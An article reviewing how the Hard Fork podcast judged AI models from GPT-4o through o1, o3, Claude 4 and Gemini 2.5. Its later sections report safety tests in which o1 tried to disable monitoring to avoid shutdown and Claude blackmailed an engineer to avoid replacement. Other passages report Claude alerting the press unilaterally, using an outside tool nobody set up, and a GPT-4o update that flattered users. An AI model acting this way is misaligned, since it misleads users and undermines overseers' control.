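# How the Hard Fork podcast assessed frontier AI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5

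## The podcast, and GPT-4o judged from a demonstration

Hard Fork was a technology podcast that The New York Times published each Friday from October 2022 to August 2026. Its hosts were Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Roose had been a technology columnist at the paper since 2017 (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). Newton, a former senior editor at The Verge, writes the newsletter Platformer. Episodes ran a little over an hour. The hosts discussed the week's news, often brought on a guest, and sometimes played a game such as pulling headlines out of a hat.

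In *Leaving The Times*, a farewell post from June 2026, Roose recalls that the hosts first pitched a show about meme stocks, the metaverse and "Web 3.0", which the Times turned down. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after Hard Fork launched, the audience grew, and the hosts decided to cover AI almost exclusively. Some 200 episodes later, they left the Times to start their own company. Their next show, Machine Gods, went to NPR, the American public radio network, which announced an October start (NPR, 2026).

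Roose told the journalism podcast Longform in 2023 that print pieces feel permanent, whereas a podcast host can admit to being unsure and tell listeners to "ask me again in a month." Most of the show's verdicts on new models were similarly tentative. The hosts gave them within days of a release and sometimes revised them later.

The releases were frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. An underlying question in the coverage was how close they were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions differ. Many people in the industry expected to reach AGI by scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power and data. "Scaling" also refers to the expectation that this will keep working. In May 2024 experts were arguing about whether it would,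 as The Conversation reported in *ChatGPT is now better than ever at faking human emotion and behaviour*.

### What OpenAI showed

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a series of live demonstrations in San Francisco on 13 May 2024. The hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, discussed it on 17 May in the episode *OpenAI’s Flirty New Assistant, Google Guts the Web and We Play HatGPT*.

The big change was in how ChatGPT handled speech. The older voice mode was a chain of three models. One turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another turned the reply into speech. The first step lost tone of voice, background noise and the difference between two speakers. The chain was also slow. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o is a single network trained on text, images and audio together, so it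 works on the sound directly. OpenAI put its average response time at 0.32 seconds, about as long as people pause in conversation.

Roose and Newton could compare GPT-4o with Turing, an AI companion Newton had talked with on air a week earlier. That Hard Fork episode, *Meet Kevin’s A.I. Friends*, covered Roose's month with AI companions. Turing took three to five seconds to answer each time, and the show had shortened the gaps in editing. It also struggled with sarcasm and could not tell the hosts' voices apart. Newton said Turing had been the state of the art the week before but paled beside the new demo. Roose correctly attributed the difference to GPT-4o's ability to process speech without transcribing it first.

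Newton first warned listeners, "You never want to trust the demo 100 percent." Neither host had used the new voice. Newton had asked for access but not received it, and the presenters at the main event had plugged the phone into the internet to be sure of a fast connection. Roose hedged in the same way in his Times column, which The Star reprinted as *AI’s ‘Her’ era has arrived* (2024), writing that most users would barely notice a lag "if the ChatGPT demos were accurate".

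The warning was necessary because ChatGPT already had a "4o" mode and a voice button that week, but the button still led to the old system. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained the mix-up in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*. OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone app on 16 May, the day before the episode came out.

The hosts were less careful elsewhere. Roose's column said ChatGPT users would get the new voice for free within weeks, but OpenAI had promised free users the model and paying subscribers an early test version of the voice. On the show, Roose also said that GPT-4o appeared to be better at a number of reasoning and coding tasks. OpenAI's own claim was more modest. It said the model matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and improved on it in other languages, vision and audio. That parity was arguably the most informative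 fact in the announcement for anyone trying to work out whether scaling was still producing better models, but the hosts didn't discuss it. Outsiders could also begin to check GPT-4o's performance on text, since text and images had started rolling out on the Monday, but the hosts spent nearly all their time on the voice, which outsiders couldn't yet test.

TheyRelied partly on their own reactions instead. Newton had coined the term "AI vertigo" for the wooziness of feeling dragged five years into the future with no idea what anyone will do about it. Roose borrowed the phrase and said he had felt it at least twice that week. He thought the voice might get a response similar to the original ChatGPT's. These reactions are weak evidence about a model, since a well-staged demo is meant to produce that feeling, but they give some indication of how far the voice was from what two people who followed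 AI for a living had expected.

### Whether the voice was useful

In the clips the hosts played, the assistant giggled, varied its pitch and said "um". An OpenAI employee named Rocky asked whether he looked presentable for a job interview, then put on a bucket hat, and the assistant teased him about it. Newton granted that all this was impressive but argued that none of it made ChatGPT a better assistant. He called it "an engagement hack" and said the filler words draw users to the product by creating the impression that it likes them, rather than improving its answers.

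Roose conceded that it might be one but thought the voice would also open up new uses. He said companies had made little use of AI voices in customer service, partly because the delay and the robotic manner put people off. He wanted to set a button on his iPhone to open ChatGPT instead of Siri. He could see himself asking it how long food keeps in the fridge, and thought it would be very useful for tutoring, which OpenAI had demonstrated with Sal Khan of Khan Academy and his son. Newton found that plausible but doubted he would talk to a computer at his desk, because typing is so much faster.

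Roose and Newton were partly talking about different features. Roose was impressed mostly by the model's speed and its ability to hear tone, which do change what a voice assistant is good for. Newton objected to the flirting, a matter of style that OpenAI could have left out. John Gruber made a similar observation on his blog, Daring Fireball (2024), on the day of the launch. He found the voice cloying and condescending, but suspected that OpenAI had turned the emotion up for the demo and could easily turn it down. If so, Roose's praise for the speed and Newton's complaint about the giggling were both justified.

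Newton also had reason to suspect that OpenAI had changed its policy. Less than a year earlier, he had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about AI girlfriends and boyfriends, and Altman had said that OpenAI did not want to build them. Now OpenAI had embraced a persona that Newton called a "generic straight guy fantasy" of a personal assistant, while Google was presenting its assistant as plainly a computer. Newton wanted to ask OpenAI what had changed, but it did not take his questions.

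Roose worried that people would become attached to the assistant. On the day of the launch, Altman had posted the single word "her", after the 2013 film in which a lonely man falls for an AI assistant. Roose wondered whether anyone at OpenAI had watched to the end, where the assistant leaves the man heartbroken. He was struck most by how OpenAI's own staff behaved. They asked ChatGPT how it was doing and laughed along with it, and one held up a note saying that he loved it. Roose reasoned that if the people who build the system treat it like a person, millions of others will too. Newton wasn't sure that the staff were fooled; he thought this was how OpenAI wanted everyone to talk to it. Roose conceded in his column that some of it might be showmanship. Neither host mentioned OpenAI's own risk scorecard for GPT-4o, which would have supported the worry better than the presenters' behaviour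 did. Of its four categories, persuasion was the only one rated "medium" rather than "low".

When Roose said the world was careening towards *Her*, Newton objected. He said the assistants in the film are sentient and act on their own, and that the story assumes someone has already achieved AGI, when "we are a long way from that." He argued that systems like GPT-4o are still predictive models that guess, even if they guess uncannily well. He did not say when he expected AGI or what test would change his mind. The demo had little bearing on how close AGI was, and Newton was right not to treat a warmer voice as evidence of a more capable mind.

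### Free access and the departures

Roose noticed that OpenAI was giving GPT-4o to free users. He inferred that the company was betting on a new wave of users and must have found a way to run the model more cheaply. OpenAI charged developers half as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-4 Turbo, which supports his inference about running costs. Newton expected the model to stay very expensive to serve to what he believed were more than 100 million users a week. He was more interested in public understanding of AI. He said people on the free plan had been judging AI by a much weaker model, so they had a limited sense of how powerful it had become.

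The segment ended with news from after the launch. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were leaving the company. The two had led the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to make sure that increasingly powerful systems act in people's interests. Newton said that the team now had no leaders and no employees that he knew of, and that he had a strong sense OpenAI had pulled back its investment in safety. Roose saw the departures as natural fallout from the board's failed attempt to fire Altman the previous November, when Sutskever had voted to remove him. Both explanations can be true, and the hosts said they wanted to know more about why the two men had left. Still, Roose told listeners that anyone who had worried about safety at OpenAI the week before should worry more now.

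### Gemini 1.5 at Google I/O

Google held its developer conference, I/O, the day after OpenAI's event, and Newton went. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Flash, a frontier model built to be fast and cheap, and an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro. The hosts spent a minute or two of the show on these models, and Roose wasn't sure whether the second was called Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini Pro 1.5.

Newton was struck that Google was extending the model's context window to two million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. He explained the context window as how much of your own material you can bring to the AI to look at. A graduate student who might have uploaded one PDF could now upload thousands of pages and ask questions about them. He added that the two-million version was only in preview, while subscribers paying $20 a month got up to one million. The argument is sensible because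 it starts from what a person would do with the feature, but it takes a capacity figure at face value. The hosts did not discuss how well the model uses all that text, which is a separate matter from how much fits.

The hosts spent most of the Google segment on AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google was putting above its search results, and on what they would do to publishers who depend on search traffic. Here the hosts had evidence beyond a keynote, because Roose had seen a screenshot of an early version offering "applum" and "bananum" as fruits whose names end in "um".

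### What happened next

The hosts talked about *Her* at length but did not ask whose voice GPT-4o was using. Within days, Scarlett Johansson, who plays the assistant in the film, said that she had declined an invitation to voice a new OpenAI model and that one of GPT-4o's voices sounded "eerily" like her own. OpenAI denied using or imitating her voice and withdrew the option, according to *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had already told The Verge that the voice was not designed to sound like Johansson. The notes to the podcast *Austin vs Linch on OpenAI* mention later reports that OpenAI commissioned the voice before approaching her. Those reports weaken the charge of imitation, though Altman had invited the comparison with his one-word post.

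Hard Fork led with the dispute on 24 May, in The New York Times' *ScarJo vs. ChatGPT + Neuralink’s First Patient Opens Up + Microsoft’s A.I. PCs* (2024). No transcript has been found. In the official description, the Times wrote that Johansson had said no and that "something got lost in translation", which doesn't show whether the hosts changed their view of the model.

On 25 June OpenAI announced that it needed another month before even a small group of subscribers could try the voice. One reason it gave was that it was still improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT Voice Mode*. Access for all paying subscribers would have to wait until the autumn, and TechRadar, in *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* (2024), contrasted that with the "coming weeks" of the original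 promise. Newton's caution was justified, though not quite for the reason he gave, which was that the voice might not work as well in users' hands. A delay to improve refusals suggests that OpenAI had shown the voice before it was ready for public release, not that the demo was faked.

The harder test of the "engagement hack" argument came almost a year later and didn't involve the voice. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that it now praised nearly anything they typed. The hosts covered this on 2 May in Hard Fork's *The Dangers of A.I. Flattery + Kevin Meets the Orb + Group Chat Chat*, after disclosing that the Times was suing OpenAI and that Newton's boyfriend worked at its rival Anthropic. This time Roose could try the model himself. He asked ChatGPT whether he was one of the smartest, most interesting humans alive, and it said yes. Newton read out a worse case,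 in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

OpenAI began rolling the update back within days. The company said it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that in this update it had given too much weight to such short-term feedback. Newton said most people prefer the more flattering model in blind comparisons, so every AI company has a reason to make its models more flattering. Roose called the episode an early example of "engagement hacking", a phrase Newton had used in May 2024 and Roose had then qualified.

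The update supported Newton's broader suspicion that making ChatGPT more appealing might not make it more useful. It didn't prove him right about the voice, because the flattery was in the text and, by OpenAI's account, came from a training mistake rather than a plan. The free access that the hosts had treated as good news also widened the update's effect. By 2025 GPT-4o was the default model for what Roose put at hundreds of millions of people, so a bad update reached all of them at once.

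There is also evidence for Roose's own fear. He had predicted that within a year there would be many such voice assistants, some with few if any safety filters. In that same May 2025 episode, Newton described a Wall Street Journal investigation into Meta's chatbots, which could engage in sexually explicit role-play in licensed celebrity voices, even on accounts registered to minors. (Meta told Newton this had happened very rarely.) On attachment, The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) profiled a woman called Ayrin who had instructed ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) reported that she had barely used it since the end of March and later left her husband for a man who also had an AI partner. Hers is one case, and it began with typed messages and a prompt she wrote herself, so she evidently did not need the giggling voice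 to become attached. In August 2025, users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a broader sign of attachment.

A live demo is decent evidence that a model can do something. In OpenAI's demo, a single model heard a man panting into a phone and almost immediately joked about vacuum cleaners, and nothing that happened later undid that evidence. The demo was poor evidence of how often the model would fail, because OpenAI had chosen the presenters, the tasks and the internet connection. Neither the demo nor a week with a review copy could have revealed the model's flattery, because OpenAI introduced that behaviour eleven months later, in a model still called GPT-4o.

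## Benchmark scores: o1, o3 and the ARC-AGI test

OpenAI's next major release, a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, gave the hosts much less to look at. The model wrote text, sometimes taking minutes to do so, and had no voice. OpenAI made its case for o1 mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Over the next few months, scores like these became part of a debate about whether AI progress was slowing down, which Newton joined.

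### How o1 works

GPT-4o starts answering as soon as it gets a question, whereas o1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) compared it to the 2022 prompting trick of telling a model to "think step by step". OpenAI trained o1 to do this without being prompted, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems and training reinforces whatever led to good results. OpenAI said this taught o1 to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one wasn't working.

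Ethan Mollick, who had early access, gave o1 a crossword. Its notes recorded that the answers for 1 Across and 1 Down began with different letters, and it then tried "CONS" in place of "LIES". GPT-4o cannot go back and change an answer before the user sees it.

OpenAI advised developers to allow about 25,000 tokens for o1's reasoning on suitable problems, and charged for those tokens without showing them. ChatGPT users saw only a summary. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning. It also said it might want to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating the user. This would work only if OpenAI didn't train the model to make that reasoning follow company policy, and it didn't want users to see the unfiltered result. Willison, who builds software on these models, was "not at all happy" that he couldn't inspect how o1 had reached an answer.

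The announcement's most important claim was that o1 did better with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Until then, scaling had mostly meant larger training runs. CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research centre, wrote that o1 seemed to set the stage for heavy continuous spending on answers as well as massive spending on training. Scaling test-time compute also made benchmark scores harder to interpret, because the same model could now score higher if someone paid for it to think longer.

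The hosts discussed o1 on 20 September, in Hard Fork's *OpenAI's Reasoning Machine + Instagram Teen Changes + Amazon RTO Drama* (2024). According to the official description, they covered what the model "has excelled at" and how it could bring forward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The description doesn't include their reasons or how much sooner they thought it might come. Hard Fork advertised the episode with a line about the model's name and its rumoured codename: "They should have just called it Strawberry. At least that's delicious."

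OpenAI's own announcement contained a reasonable argument for shorter timelines. If bigger training runs stopped producing gains, developers now had something else to scale, and they had barely started on it. The scores were good too. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that o1 got 74 percent on a qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad and beat PhD-level experts on a set of graduate science questions.

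But Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, warned that strong results on those two tests don't "necessarily translate to something that a user can feel." He found it hard to come up with questions that he could grade and that o1 got right but GPT-4o got wrong. Human evaluators preferred the preview of o1 to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and maths, but preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. Willison expected to keep using mostly GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The maths scores were evidence only of ability in maths, and whether the method could lead to superintelligence depended on how well it would work on tasks that are harder to grade.

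### Newton and Marcus on the slowdown

By November 2024, several people with inside knowledge were saying that the older kind of scaling had begun to give disappointing results. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of large language models, collected their remarks. He counted Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen among the sceptics. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google had both said that the field would probably need new breakthroughs.

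Newton spent a weekend that month at the Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and was struck by how differently people inside and outside the field criticised it. On 5 December, the day before Hard Fork covered the conference, he published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer. He divided critics into two camps. The first, mostly outsiders, holds that "AI is fake and sucks." The second, mostly people who build or study the systems, thinks AI is "real and dangerous", and Newton put himself in that camp.

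By "real" he meant a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the next year. He gave most weight to his file of new uses for AI, which was growing faster as the year went on. In two of the examples, a bank had halved its customers' losses to scams, and researchers had pieced together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh.

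Newton complained that sceptics were "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while its developers raised the ceiling. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and by 2023 GPT-4 got them all right. Newton quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who had described a cycle in which a critic picks a task that supposedly needs true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic picks a slightly harder one. Marcus replied to Newton by email that the models often learn the exact examples he publishes but still miss slight variations. He also compared the record of scaling so far to the growth of babies, who "double in size every month or two until they don't."

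The essay was more cautious about o1 than its title suggests. OpenAI had just launched a $200-a-month subscription with a stronger version, o1 pro, and Newton saw this as only another possible step towards superintelligence, writing that it "was not radical, exponential progress". He was more concerned by OpenAI's safety tests. When testers made it appear that o1 was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. Newton thought this was probably no reason to panic, since OpenAI had left the model free to act deviously.

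He predicted that AI would transform human life, "potentially quite radically", and do great good and great harm. In the nearer term, he expected many people to pay $200 a month or more for help with code, maths or science, and he feared what would happen once anyone could download a model as strong as o1. He gave no date for superintelligence and wrote that nobody knew whether language models would reach it. Mind Matters (2024) nevertheless summarised him as insisting that it was coming soon.

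Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He objected above all to a passage in which Newton associated him with the view that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and that language models will fade as NFTs did. Marcus said he had told Newton by email that AGI would come but would need new ideas. He thinks that AI is real, that language models are overrated, and that they are already dangerous, partly because an unreliable system can still produce propaganda or help target a weapon. This combination of views fits neither of Newton's two camps.

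Marcus was right on this point, and Newton partly conceded it in his essay, writing that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", only that his arguments are useful to people who do. Others made the same complaint. Benjamin Riley proposed at least nine groups of sceptics instead of two camps, and Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, agreed that Riley's "Technical AI Skeptics" label suited him. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real and the hype is manufactured. Marcus also suspected that some items on Newton's list of uses came from other, specialised systems, although Newton had said that by "AI" he meant generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT.

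Newton defended himself in a follow-up for paying subscribers, and Marcus responded again in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, where he stated his forecast more exactly. He used "diminishing returns" to mean that extra data and computing power could still improve models, but the gains were no longer as large or as predictable as in 2020 to 2022. His newest evidence was a table in which Google's Gemini 2 was only modestly better than Gemini 1.5, with a rise from 34.3 to 35.1 on one benchmark. He thought the hundreds of billions going into scaling were unlikely to pay off. He also wanted Newton to have him on Hard Fork to debate the question.

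The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted a dedicated AI regulator and thought society should prepare for much more powerful systems in case the sceptics were wrong about the pace. Marcus said he'd bet a lot on diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it." They disagreed about whether models were getting more capable in general or just getting better at questions like those in their training data. One way to find out is to test models on unpublished puzzles.

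### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. In a simple case, the inputs might contain closed blue outlines and the outputs the same outlines filled in with yellow. The solver then gets a grid with a differently shaped outline and has to produce the filled version, with every square correct. People find many of these puzzles easy. Knowing a lot of facts helps little, because each puzzle has its own rule.

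Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in four years. On 20 December 2024, fifteen days after Newton's essay, OpenAI announced o3. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, whose puzzles are not on the public internet, while keeping within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. With about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%.

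Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that a separate run on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle, and scored 82.8%. The high-compute run scored 91.5% on the same puzzles, at a price OpenAI did not disclose. If cost rises in step with computing power, that run cost about $2,900 a puzzle, or more than $1.1 million for the set. The roughly 35 additional correct answers would then have cost about $33,000 each. Extra test-time compute did improve the score, but the last few points were extremely expensive, so the cheaper run is a better guide to what an ordinary user could expect.

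| Result on ARC-AGI-1 | Score | Approximate cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | not given |
| o3, semi-private set, within the cost limit | 75.7% | not given |
| o3, semi-private set, 172 times the compute | 87.5% | not disclosed |
| o3, 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | $17 |
| o3, 400 public puzzles, 172 times the compute | 91.5% | $2,900, if cost follows compute |

Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". His opinion carries weight because he had built the test and had long doubted that language models could pass it. He also wrote that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to reaching AGI. o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, which he took as a sign that it differs fundamentally from human intelligence, and he expected it to do much worse on the next version of the test. These judgements are compatible because a system can learn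 to adapt to new grid puzzles, which no earlier GPT model could do well, and still lack many human abilities.

Some of the gap between o3 and GPT-4o on ARC-AGI may come from familiarity with the format, because the o3 that Chollet tested had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles. The benchmark provides them for that purpose, and the test puzzles were different. Familiarity with the format can't easily explain o3's gains on other tests. According to notes Willison took during OpenAI's broadcast, o3 scored 96.7% on a competition maths exam, against 83.3% for o1, and 87.7% on the graduate science questions, against 78.0%. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* called the model "a step change as influential as the release of GPT-4."

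The scores were evidence against the idea that progress had become merely incremental, so Newton was closer to right about the pace. Marcus also had a fair claim to be right about the method, because he had told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because of "other things beyond more data and compute". An OpenAI researcher quoted in *o3 oh my* described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from scaling up that training further. So the industry had needed a new technique, but it had found one quickly, applied it to the language models Marcus considered overrated, and gone back to scaling.

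### Hard Fork on o3

o3 arrived at an awkward time for a weekly show. The episode of 20 December was about Amazon's delivery drones, the next was a guest programme on kitchen gear, and the one after that offered predictions and listeners' questions. The hosts came to o3 on 10 January, in Hard Fork's *Meta Goes MAGA Mode +A Big Month in A.I. + HatGPT* (2025). The description says they would explain why 2025 was "already shaping up to be a huge year in A.I.", and names o3, Gemini 2.0 and the Chinese company DeepSeek as "stirring discussion that superintelligence is near." That puts o3 at the centre of the excitement without committing either host to the conclusion.

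Many other people did draw that conclusion. Wiblin (2026) recalls that after o1 and o3, forecasts of transformative AI within a few years spread through the field in early 2025. In the second half of the year, forecasts moved to dates even later than people had given before reasoning models. Part of the difficulty was that outsiders couldn't use o3 in January. They had OpenAI's charts and Chollet's report, but couldn't test whether the model would be as impressive on their own work.

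They had to wait until April for o3. Sam Altman had planned not to release it separately, but on 4 April he announced a "change of plans" in a post quoted by Willison (2025), saying that o3 would come out in a couple of weeks and GPT-5 a few months later. The released model was not the system Chollet had tested. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 at its medium setting, where it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025. But by early 2026 the best models scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-2. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover.

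Opinion on o3 was divided after its release. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?* introduced it as a "powerful but confusing release" that the economist Tyler Cowen had called AGI. Hard Fork's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT* (2025), which came out two days after o3, didn't mention the model. The hosts had given the AI segment to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, partly because listeners had been asking for a more sceptical guest.

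Narayanan accepted that AI's capabilities were improving rapidly and might improve faster still once AI helped to develop AI, but he doubted that this would soon transform society. In his view, a system's power depends on where people deploy it and how much control they give it, as well as on what it can do. When one host objected that ChatGPT already had about 500 million users, Narayanan answered that many used it lightly. A study that measured intensity of use had found about one hour per working week, and he said that by this measure adoption was no faster than it had been for the personal computer. He added that developers who claim AI can replace a job often have a narrow idea of what the job involves.

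That is a better objection to reading too much into o3's scores than the claim that the models only match patterns, because it holds even if every score is accurate. o3's ARC-AGI result was evidence that it could solve a type of problem GPT-4o had failed at, but the test didn't measure whether a company would trust o3 with a month of unsupervised work. Newton liked this "much smarter, more nuanced kind of AI skepticism", and pointed out that Narayanan didn't think deep learning was hitting a wall. The December dispute was evidently still on the hosts' minds, since one asked "Did Gary Marcus write that?" when the other brought up a 1940 magazine article that told readers not to lose sleep over the atomic bomb.

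## Interviews with developers: Claude, Gemini and the case for scaling

Narayanan studies AI from outside the companies that make it. Between February and June 2025, the hosts also interviewed executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, often within days of a release. These executives knew about failed tests and unreleased models that outsiders couldn't examine, but they had products to sell.

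### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

The first interview was with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hard Fork's *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025) appeared on 28 February, days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reasoning mode called "extended thinking". The episode description mentions the new model, the AI race against China, and Amodei's hopes and fears for the next two years. One listing leads with the line "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens", but doesn't identify the speaker or explain what "it" is. No transcript has been found, and the available sources don't record what Amodei claimed for the model's coding, what danger he expected within months, or how hard the hosts pressed him. In May, the hosts recalled Amodei telling them that he felt excited but also a little melancholy as AI advanced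 at coding, which he had worked hard to be good at.

Amodei had a specific reason to be afraid that month. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February, senior members of his safety team warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. The warning came from a controlled trial, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet retelling an investigation by TIME. When the results arrived, Anthropic's testers still weren't sure whether the model was safe, and the company held it back for ten days. The delay is better evidence of concern than a warning in an interview, because the company lost time against its competitors, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous. On 22 May, Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that Anthropic's chief scientist thought the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make such weapons.

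Anthropic announced Claude 4 that same week, in two versions called Opus and Sonnet. Mike Krieger, its chief product officer and a co-founder of Instagram, discussed them on 30 May in Hard Fork's *The A.I. Jobpocalypse + Building at Anthropic with Mike Krieger* (2025). Anthropic had publicised a job in which Claude worked on code for the Japanese company Rakuten for seven hours without stopping. One host asked why that was a good thing, since a better model might have finished sooner. Krieger agreed it was fair to ask whether Claude had done a 20-hour job in seven hours or spent seven hours on a 50-minute one. He said it was a large refactor (a reorganisation of existing code) and compared it to a migration at Instagram that had taken about 20 engineers a month. When the hosts asked whether Rakuten's staff had really been able to walk away until it was done, he said only that this was his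 understanding. The host was right to question the seven-hour figure, because running time is weak evidence of ability unless you know how long a person would need and how good the result was.

The hosts then turned to a safety test in which testers gave Claude fictional company emails showing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* that Claude often threatened to expose the affair. In another test, Claude found faked data from a drug trial and tried to alert the authorities and the press. Krieger called such behaviour "bugs rather than features" and the blackmail scenario very contrived. Asked whether rival models would do the same, he said "We don't know" but suspected they would. One host added that people on X had tried the scenario on o3 and found much the same thing. Goldman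 (2025) argued in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that people also need to understand what these tests mean. Krieger helped by explaining that the testers had built the situation to provoke bad behaviour, and that Anthropic could respond with more training or by withholding certain tools.

Krieger's most useful story was about a much smaller failure in an early prototype for Amazon's Alexa+. The alarm tool was broken, so Claude set a 36-hour timer instead. Krieger had also heard from a customer who asked Claude for a spoken version of a text. Claude found a free speech tool online, pasted in the text and recorded the result, though nobody had programmed it to do that. Both stories show a tendency to work around obstacles, which helped the customer but was annoying in the Alexa+ prototype. A benchmark might score the speech recording as a success and never include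 a case like the timer. But Krieger picked both anecdotes himself, and they don't show how often Claude does either.

Roose and Newton drew different conclusions from the new models. Earlier in the episode, Roose had argued that systems able to carry out long tasks might soon eliminate many entry-level office jobs. He was especially struck by demonstrations of models playing Pokémon. Researchers had told him that similar training would teach a model to do the work of a paralegal or a junior consultant. When Roose said Google's Gemini 2.5 had finished the whole game, Newton corrected him, saying "One of the games," and added that Anthropic's Claude had been playing a different one, so the results weren't directly comparable.

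Newton also pointed to a database of more than 100 cases in which lawyers had cited material AI had made up. Roose replied that code either runs or doesn't, and that most office work is harder to train for because it has no such clear signal of success. He still thought the AI companies could work through one industry after another by collecting data and building training exercises, because that was what they said when they were being candid. Newton thought "basically the same things" would happen but would take several more years.

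### Google catches up

Google had looked clumsy a year earlier, when its AI Overviews gave people false and absurd answers and Hard Fork released *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability*. The hosts recorded *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (23 May 2025) at Google's headquarters during its I/O conference, and Newton said the company had "a lot more swagger and confidence" about AI. In 2023 it was still promoting a chatbot called Bard and seemed insecure about having lost the lead to OpenAI, but now it seemed to believe it could win the race.

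Some of the hosts' evidence for the change was quantitative. Google said its Gemini app had 400 million monthly users. The hosts took this figure more seriously than the 1.5 billion people who saw AI Overviews, because people have to seek out the app, whereas Google puts the overviews in their search results. The app's user count is evidence of demand, but not of how good Gemini is compared with Claude or ChatGPT. Gemini also led LMArena, a leaderboard built from people's votes on rival models' answers. The hosts themselves noted that Meta had made 27 versions of a model to find one that would do well there, which was a reason to distrust the leaderboard.

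Roose had spent a few weeks with AI Mode, Google's new search tab for longer questions. He found it cleaner than ordinary search but thought it did too much, consulting 72 websites to find the price of a Costco membership. Newton hadn't found it as useful, but he did buy Google's new $250-a-month subscription during the keynote. Both were wary of a promised feature that would draft emails in the user's own style. Newton reasoned that if this were easy, it would already exist. Roose applied a stricter standard than he had to GPT-4o's voice, saying he would believe in the feature once he could use it, because Apple had demonstrated a set of AI features the year before and never launched half of them.

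Roose and Newton disagreed about how far Google had changed. Roose thought the company was becoming "AGI-pilled", meaning that its staff had begun to take AGI seriously after treating it a few years earlier as an eccentric interest of DeepMind's in London. Newton saw AI going into "Google shape holes" and little sign that anyone was starting from scratch. When the hosts put Roose's theory to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, he agreed with it. He had reason to, since the theory flatters his lab. But a year later he closed the 2026 conference by saying "We’re at the foothills of the singularity", and he told Semafor that he had chosen the line deliberately after some debate. That supports Roose's reading of how Google's leaders talk, but it doesn't settle Newton's objection, which was about what they build.

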